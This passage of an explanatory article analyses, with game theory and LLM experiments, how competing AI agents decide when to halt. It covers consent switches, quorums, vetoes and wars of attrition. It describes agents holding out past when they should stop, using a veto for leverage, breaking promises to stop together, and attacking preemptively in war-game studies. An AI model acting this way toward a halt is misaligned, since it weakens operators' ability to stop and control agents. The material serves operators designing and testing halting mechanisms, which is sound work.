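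The switch has to be the only way to stop. If B could also stop alone, A could withhold consent, wait for B to give up, and collect the prize as before.

The switch has a larger effect for the two agents in the disaster race. In the score contest, both would consent at about hour 1, the common stopping time they would have chosen, instead of racing to hour 3.47. In the example with doubtful trust, consenting is worth about 1.9 points at odds of 0.09, more than any plan in the table. An agent that consents loses nothing if its rival never does, because it keeps running in the meantime. It should therefore consent however little it trusts the rival and however slowly news travels. Fudenberg and Koh don't study such a switch, so this result applies their payoffs to different rules.

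Requiring unanimity makes some agents continue longer than they want when they prefer different stopping times. If A would like a joint halt at hour 2 and B at hour 6, A consents at hour 2 and has to wait for B. The agent that wants to continue longest therefore determines when they all stop. The delay tends to grow with the number of agents. If each agent's preferred hour is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10, the last consent comes at hour 6.7 on average with two agents and at hour 9.1 with ten.

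Each agent also has a veto, which it could use to demand something in return for its consent. A faulty agent could block the halt by accident. If each of 100 agents has an independent 1% chance of never consenting, all of them consent only 37% of the time.

*Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) analyses a similar rule for committees that pay to gather information and must decide when to stop. Members can change their minds until the committee stops. The committee may search for too long if stopping requires unanimity, and it stops too early if any one member can end the search. Greater disagreement among members makes both problems worse.

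Zhou also finds that unanimity can have the opposite effect and lead a member to agree to stop sooner. A member who decided alone could continue for a while and quit if the results were discouraging. Under unanimity, the others might refuse to let it quit, so continuing is less attractive. An agent that is unsure how its work will turn out may likewise agree to stop earlier than it would if it decided alone.

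If two members of Zhou's committee continue for longer than either would have chosen alone, they must have failed to coordinate. The same failure can happen with the switch. If A expects B never to consent, A's consent changes nothing, so A has no reason to give it. The operator can make this less likely by attaching no penalty to consent and leaving it in force until the agent withdraws it.

### Why a smaller quorum brings back the waiting

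Requiring fewer agents to consent may deal with vetoes, depending on what happens to the agents that haven't consented.

Suppose that all agents are halted once a quorum consents. With ten agents and preferred hours spread as before, the eighth consent comes at hour 7.3 on average, compared with 9.1 for the tenth. This agrees with Zhou's finding that a committee typically stops sooner when more groups of members have the power to stop it. A quorum also copes well with faulty agents. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of never consenting, a quorum of 95 is reached more than 99.9% of the time. But the operator must be able to halt agents that haven't consented, and if it can, consent is mainly useful for showing when most agents are ready.

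If only the agents that consent have to halt, each agent would rather let the others consent. With three agents and a quorum of two, the agent that doesn't consent keeps the pool to itself. This is the same as the earlier contest of three agents for one place, so the agents have the same reasons to hold out. If the halt requires unanimous consent, no agent can keep running while the other two halt.

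The same problem arises if everyone halts but an agent loses something by consenting, perhaps because it has to hand in its unfinished work. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes a game of this kind, in which a group needs a certain number of volunteers. Volunteers take a loss whether or not the group succeeds, and everyone suffers a larger loss if too few volunteer.

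Suppose that ten agents need eight consents, that each agent that consents loses 2 points, and that all ten lose 10 points each if fewer than eight consent. An agent's consent makes a difference only if exactly seven of the other nine also consent. If the other nine are certain to consent, the agent does better by withholding its consent and keeping its 2 points, but all ten can reason this way. In the best equilibrium in which they all use the same plan, each consents with a probability of about 89%, and the group falls short of eight about 10% of the time. If consenting meant losing more than about 3.1 points, no agent would consent in any equilibrium of this kind.

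When all ten consents are necessary, an agent that expects the other nine to consent knows that its own will decide the matter. It is then willing to pay anything up to 10 points. So if every agent is able to consent, unanimity can succeed where a smaller quorum fails. (Under either rule, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody consents because nobody expects the others to.)

If agents can choose when to volunteer as well as whether to, they wait. Kambe (2019), in *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type*, studies a group that needs just one volunteer. Suppose each of several identical agents gets 10 points when one of them halts, the one that halts loses 4, and all discount the future at a rate of 0.1 an hour. An agent that volunteers now nets 6 points, so it loses 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points an hour by waiting. If another agent halts first, it saves 4 points.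 As usual, dividing the hourly loss by the amount saved gives the others' combined hazard of halting, which is 0.6/4 = 0.15 an hour.

With two agents, one therefore comes forward after 3.3 hours on average. With ten agents, the average wait rises to 6 hours, for the same reason as in the earlier contest of 11 agents for 10 places.

This calculation assumes that every agent can volunteer. Kambe shows that only one equilibrium remains if there is a small chance that each agent can't or won't. In that equilibrium, some players may wait at the start and begin to volunteer later, while others become increasingly likely to be unable to help. Players tend to volunteer sooner if they are impatient, lose little by volunteering or gain a lot from the result. The overall rate at which a volunteer comes forward falls or stays the same over time, so a group that hasn't found one early may wait a long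 time. In this version, an extra player raises the chance that someone volunteers immediately. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023), in which each player knows only its own value, also divides the contest into stages, with players becoming active at different dates.

In theory, agents could end the wait if they knew how their costs differed. *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), a paper on blockchain security, summarises Weesie's result that the player with the lowest cost volunteers immediately if the benefit shrinks over time and the players' costs differ. But people often failed to do this in the volunteering experiment described earlier.

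Kambe leaves open what happens when a group needs several volunteers, as a quorum usually does. An operator can avoid the question by ensuring that agents lose nothing by consenting and by halting everyone on the same terms when the quorum is reached. If some agents have to keep running, the operator can name in advance which ones must halt, so that no agent gains by waiting to see who else comes forward.

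## Testing the predictions on real AI agents

Few experiments have recorded when language models stop. Most of the evidence comes from games that share only one feature with a halting contest, such as a deadline or an advantage in moving first. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. None of them uses an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays whether or not it wins. The war of attrition is a kind of all-pay auction, because waiting reduces both agents' payoffs, whichever one wins.

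### Agents that lose track of time

An agent can't time its stop well if it doesn't know how much time has passed. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate. Either could accept the latest proposal, make another or walk away. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute.

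Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when the prompt gave the time limit only at the start. When every message also showed the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 97 of 300 (32%). The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the odds that an agent accepted a given offer were six times as high when it could see the time left.

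The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was five to nine messages instead of a number of seconds. So it could negotiate under a limit, although a message limit is also easier because long messages count the same as short ones. Not knowing the time was only part of the problem, since a line in every turn that urged the agents to hurry, without giving any numbers, led to more deals than the countdown did.

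Sehgal and colleagues tested ten model configurations, and the countdown produced a statistically significant improvement in five. The share of deals closed rose from 45% to 72% for GPT-4.1 and from 12% to 27% for GPT-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never closed more than 4% of deals, so its results are weak evidence about its ability to track time. Qwen3-8B with reasoning off closed about 31% with or without the countdown. With reasoning on, it generated about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per message and ran out of time after a few turns.

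In May 2026 they tried two other prompts on three of the models. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, and the other told the agents to work out the remaining time themselves. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Ranges cover two batches of runs.

| Model | Limit given once | Limit repeated each turn | Told to work out the time left | Shown the time left |
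|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40–43 | 47 | 56 | 68–70 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2 | 7 | 36 | 23–24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16–19 | 16 | 14 | 28–35 |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest benefited more from working out the time than from seeing it, but working out the time could also lead a model to close fewer deals. When the researchers removed the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of deals if told the limit once, but only 21% to 60% if also told to track the time.

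Two agents that lose track of time might run past a strict deadline because neither noticed it, and a larger lateness penalty would not help. An operator can reduce this risk by showing the time left at every decision or stating the deadline as a number of decisions. The experiment had no human comparison group. It also tested deals, which need both agents to agree, whereas either agent can halt alone. All the models tested have since been superseded, so the percentages are less useful than the finding that small changes to the prompt could have a large effect.

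### A standoff between two copies of Gemma

One experiment does use a war of attrition. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, decide in each period whether to continue or surrender. The agents could exchange messages. An agent that outlasted its rival won 5 points. Each agent lost 2 points for waiting in the first period, 1 in the second, half a point in the third and so on. The game ended in period 30 if neither agent had surrendered.

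With these numbers, an agent can never lose more than 4 points in total by waiting, which is less than the prize. The loss from waiting halves each period, so in the mixed equilibrium the chance of surrender also roughly halves. Between a quarter and a half of pairs should therefore still be waiting at period 30, depending on whether an agent can surrender before losing any points.

Huh and Mohapatra report that games tended to end early even before they gave the model any extra training. This fits a high initial hazard, but they don't estimate one. In a notable share of games both agents surrendered, especially near the end. Some of these surrenders were not choices, because the software recorded any game that reached period 30 as a mutual surrender. It also treated an unreadable answer as a decision to continue. An operator running a similar test should log unreadable answers and forced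 stops separately, because otherwise a spike at the deadline may reflect only formatting errors.

After further training on the game, mutual surrenders disappeared and more games ended with one agent giving way. But the agents were prompted to aim for an equilibrium and rewarded in training for choices that matched one. The result is evidence that a model can learn equilibrium play, but it doesn't show how long a model would hold out if it were prompted and trained only to maximize points.

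The agents found it harder to agree on who should give way in Chicken, a one-period standoff in which each player wants the other to swerve. Exactly one agent was supposed to swerve, but they often failed to coordinate this, even after training and several rounds of messages. They succeeded reliably once a separately trained model could add short statements to their instructions. This is some reason for an operator to name the agent that should stop first instead of leaving the agents to discuss it.

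### Racing to move first

The game in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, the study of war and peace described at the start, is closer to a rush. In each period, agents running the same model chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt assigned no points but ranked the outcomes from best to worst as attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while at peace. If "stopping" means attacking, L exceeds B and B exceeds F, so this is a preemption game.

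GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games under each set of rules, 320 games in all.

| Rules in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Games that ended in war | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 52% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% | 78% |
| Two agents, known to last ten periods | 100% | 65% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages, unknown length | 42.5% | 21% |

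Under the third set of rules, the agents knew that the game would last at most ten periods. The other games had the same limit, but the agents didn't know it. In period 10 there is no future peace to protect, so attacking is better whatever the rival does. Once both agents expect war in period 10, they have no peace to protect in period 9 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. Only one of the games with a known end stayed peaceful until period 10. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games of unknown length, but all 20 of its games with a known end led to war.

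The models also generated explanations of their choices. When the last period was known, 27% of the explanations used this backward reasoning, compared with 1% when it wasn't. The explanations changed in the same direction as the behaviour, though they may not reveal what caused the choices.

Non-binding messages made war less likely. However, in 27 of the 34 wars that still occurred, one agent attacked while the other held back. An operator who relies on agents' promises to stop together should similarly expect some agents to stop and be left exposed when others don't.

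The game only partly resembles a rush to halt, because an attack hurts the rival, while a halt usually helps it. The prompt also gave no points or hourly payoffs, so theory can't predict a date unless the end is known. A closer test would give the agents explicit payoff curves for moving first (L) and second (F), and check whether the first move comes when the curves cross.

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which usually makes the pot grow. Theory typically predicts that the first player will take immediately. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) tested models in games with six decision points, where the taker got 75% of the pot and the other player got 25%. GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B took almost every time at most of these points. GPT-5.1 always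 passed in a "fair-end" version, and in a "zero-end" version its chance of taking rose sharply only in the second half of the game.

So the same rules can produce an immediate stop with one model and a long wait with another. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) also found persistent differences between models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. But in the game of war and peace, GPT-5 was the most aggressive model, with 96% of its games ending in war, compared with 85% for Gemini. The model versions differed as well as the games, so a model's record in one contest is a poor guide to how it will behave in another.

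### Choosing at random

The prediction of a constant hazard holds only if agents pick their stopping times unpredictably. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests whether models can act unpredictably in matching pennies. In this game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so both should randomise. The models made the same choice nearly every time. Even when the researchers gave them the probabilities to use, the models usually chose the more likely action.

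An opponent needed relatively few observations to exploit this. Similarly, when Huh and Mohapatra trained one copy of Gemma to win at matching pennies against an untrained copy, the trained copy finished well ahead. In a standoff, an agent that learned when its rival usually quits could wait until just after that time.

With a random-number tool, the models could mostly randomize according to a given set of probabilities, but they still didn't choose the equilibrium ones. A player's equilibrium probabilities depend on its rival's prize and not its own, as in a standoff between unequal agents. The models responded to their own prize, as people do, and some stopped using the tool when that prize rose. If they do the same in a standoff, the agent with more at stake will probably hold out longer, the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts.

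Predictable choices are a particular problem between copies of one model. Two copies that always chose alike would tie every time. In the basic two-agent game, 25 of the 52 wars had only one attacker, so copies don't always choose alike. An operator can measure how closely the copies' choices are linked by counting ties, after accounting for agents deciding at intervals rather than continuously.

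Suppose both agents decide at the same moment, once every Δ hours. If the rival stops, which it does with probability q, an agent that continues wins V. If the rival also continues, the agent loses cΔ points before the next decision. Stopping and continuing are equally good when qV = (1 − q)cΔ, so

q = cΔ/(V + cΔ).

If the agents choose independently, and each stops with probability q at each decision, a share q/(2 − q) of contests end in a tie. In the base case, with c = 1 and V = 10, hourly decisions give q = 9.1% and ties in about 5% of contests. Decisions every five hours give q = 33% and ties in 20%. With hourly decisions, 20 ties in 100 contests would be strong evidence that the agents' choices were linked.

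### Checking what the agents are trying to do

An agent's stopping time can also differ from the theory's prediction because the agent isn't pursuing the stated score. Running it alone before giving it a rival is a good way to check. An agent that loses 1 point an hour, with no prize to wait for, should stop immediately. If it runs for four hours, something other than the score is keeping it going. It may have misread the request or want to finish its work.

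As a second check, the operator can multiply c and V by ten, which should leave the stopping times unchanged. If the times change, the agent is responding to the size of the numbers. Huh and Mohapatra told their agents to look for an equilibrium, but the operator should leave that instruction out to see how the agents respond to the payoffs alone.

*Do Language Models Mix?* recommends assessing separately whether agents can arrive at a random stopping plan and whether they can carry one out. The operator should therefore also do two sets of runs. In one, the agents choose for themselves whether to stop. In the other, the prompt gives an hourly stopping probability of 9.1%, and a tool supplies the random numbers. If only the second set produces a steady hazard, the agents can carry out the plan but don't arrive at it themselves.

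### Estimating the hazard

Once the first agent stops, the operator can't see how long the survivor would have held out. Statisticians call the survivor's stopping time "censored", meaning that the operator knows only that it is later than the moment the contest ended. The survivor's hours before that moment still count, because it could have stopped during them. For a constant hazard, the estimate is

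λ̂ = observed stops / total hours in which an agent could have stopped.

Suppose four contests end with first stops at hours 2, 3, 5 and 10. The contests last 20 hours in total, and both agents are at risk of stopping throughout, so there are four stops in 40 agent-hours and the estimated hazard is λ̂ = 4/40 = 0.1 per hour. Ignoring the agents that had not stopped would double the estimate to 0.2, because the average stopping time is 5 hours. A contest that reaches its deadline before either agent stops adds agent-hours but no stop.

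For a constant hazard, the standard error of the estimate λ̂ is roughly λ̂/√n, where n is the number of stops. With 100 stops, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 0.1 has an interval from about 0.08 to 0.12.

Testing the theory requires changing the payoffs, because an agent that quit 10% of the time each hour out of habit would also produce an estimate close to c/V in the base case. The theory predicts that doubling V will halve the hazard and doubling c will double it. About 33 stops under each set of terms give an 80% chance of detecting a twofold change. The same chance of detecting a 20% change requires about 470 stops under each.

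These figures assume that every run is independent, which is optimistic if all the runs use one prompt. If the operator uses ten wordings with ten runs each, and the correlation between runs with the same wording is 0.2, the 100 stops give only as much information as about 36 independent ones. The margin then grows from 20% to about 33%. New wordings are therefore more useful than extra runs of an old one. The operator should also swap the agents' labels and the order of the options, because the order affected the models' choices in matching pennies.

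The operator needs to treat stops at hour 0 separately, because the standoff also has equilibria in which one agent gives way immediately. It can report the share of contests that end at hour 0 and estimate the hazard from the rest. To check whether the hazard is constant, the operator can compare the first five hours of those remaining contests with the later hours, though this comparison is less precise than the overall estimate. With 100 stops in the base case, about 63 would come in the first five hours and 37 later, so the hazard would have to change by about half for the difference to be clear.

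Asking each agent for its planned stopping hour before the contest avoids censoring because the operator sees both plans. But people held out longer when they committed in advance than when they watched their losses grow, and a model's stated plan may differ from what it does. It makes sense to collect plans in some runs and live decisions in others.

### Recognising the behaviour in a log

A single log is often consistent with several explanations, so the table pairs each pattern with a change that should help to confirm it.

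| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents run at a loss, and stops arrive at a steady rate | Each is holding out for the prize | Double V. Stops should come half as often |
| Stops cluster as soon as stopping first pays more than stopping second, often with ties | A rush to stop | Remove the reward for stopping first. The agents should run longer |
| Work speeds up before an expected halt, but stopping times stay the same | A rush to act | Run one agent alone. If it speeds up too, the cause isn't a race with the rival |
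| Voluntary stops cease some hours before T, and many pairs reach it | Waiting for a share at the deadline | Move T four hours later. The quiet period should move with it |
| Stops bunch at the last decision before T | Avoiding the deadline charge | Raise the charge. A larger share of the agents should stop then |
| Many pairs run past T whatever the charge | The agents have not noticed the time | Show the time left at every decision |

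The last two rows are the easiest to confuse with a fault in the experiment. An agent might decide in time to stop but send its answer too late, so the log should record when the agent received the request, when it answered and when the stop took effect.

### Whether one stop causes another

Agents may stop close together because one agent's decision to stop leads others to stop, because they are all reacting to the same event, or because they are so similar that they reach the same decision separately. The cause matters to an operator because persuading one agent to stop will lead others to stop only if the agents influence each other.

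*Interdependent Hitting Times* (Abbring and Yu, 2026) shows how to separate these causes in "synchronization games", where one player's stop makes the others more willing to stop. The paper's example is two large stores in a declining shopping mall, each of which attracts customers for the other. In the base case, a rival's stop instead makes running more attractive, but synchronization games could describe agents that depend on each other's work.

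In the model, business conditions fluctuate, and each store has two thresholds: it tolerates worse conditions while the other store is open than it does alone. Suppose two AI agents follow the same rule, with higher numbers meaning worse conditions. Agent A stops at 5 while B is running and at 3 if alone, and B stops at 7 while A is running and at 4 if alone. When conditions reach 5, A stops. B is now alone and conditions are already past 4, so it stops at the same moment. If B's threshold alone were 6, it would continue until conditions reached that level.

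Exact ties are informative because the model doesn't allow conditions to worsen in sudden jumps. If agents have different thresholds and don't influence each other, shared conditions will make their stopping times correlated but not identical. Abbring and Yu measure similarity using the players' observed characteristics. Comparing groups with different characteristics shows how conditions change, and the gap between the first and second stops helps show how thresholds vary. An operator can make the analysis easier by pairing players at random or by having the same players face fresh conditions several times.

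AI agents could break the model's assumptions that there are no sudden jumps and that agents have different thresholds. An outage can cause a sudden jump for every agent at once, and two copies with the same prompt may have exactly the same threshold. In either case, agents would stop at the same time, which would look as if one had influenced another.

The operator can avoid much of this difficulty with a simple experiment that hides the agents' stops from each other in a randomly chosen half of the groups. If 30% of groups tie when the stops are visible and 12% when they are hidden, seeing the other agent stop accounts for about 18 percentage points of the tie rate. The operator could also halt one agent at a random hour and compare the others' hazard of stopping before and after. The hazard should rise in a synchronization game, while in the base case the remaining agent should carry on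 and finish the jobs.

Estimating the full model takes much more data than estimating one hazard. Abbring and Yu tested their methods on simulated games. With 500 two-player games, the standard error for the strength of mutual influence was about 18% of the true value, giving a 95% margin of error of about 35%. With 2,000 games, the standard error fell to about 9%, but each fit took around 25 hours of computing. A faster method, which is less precise in small samples, handled 50,000 games of 20 players each.

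They suggest adapting the approach to wars of attrition and preemption games, which would require allowing for mixed strategies and other kinds of multiple equilibria. For two agents competing for a prize, it is more practical to start by counting stops per agent-hour and repeating the count under different terms.
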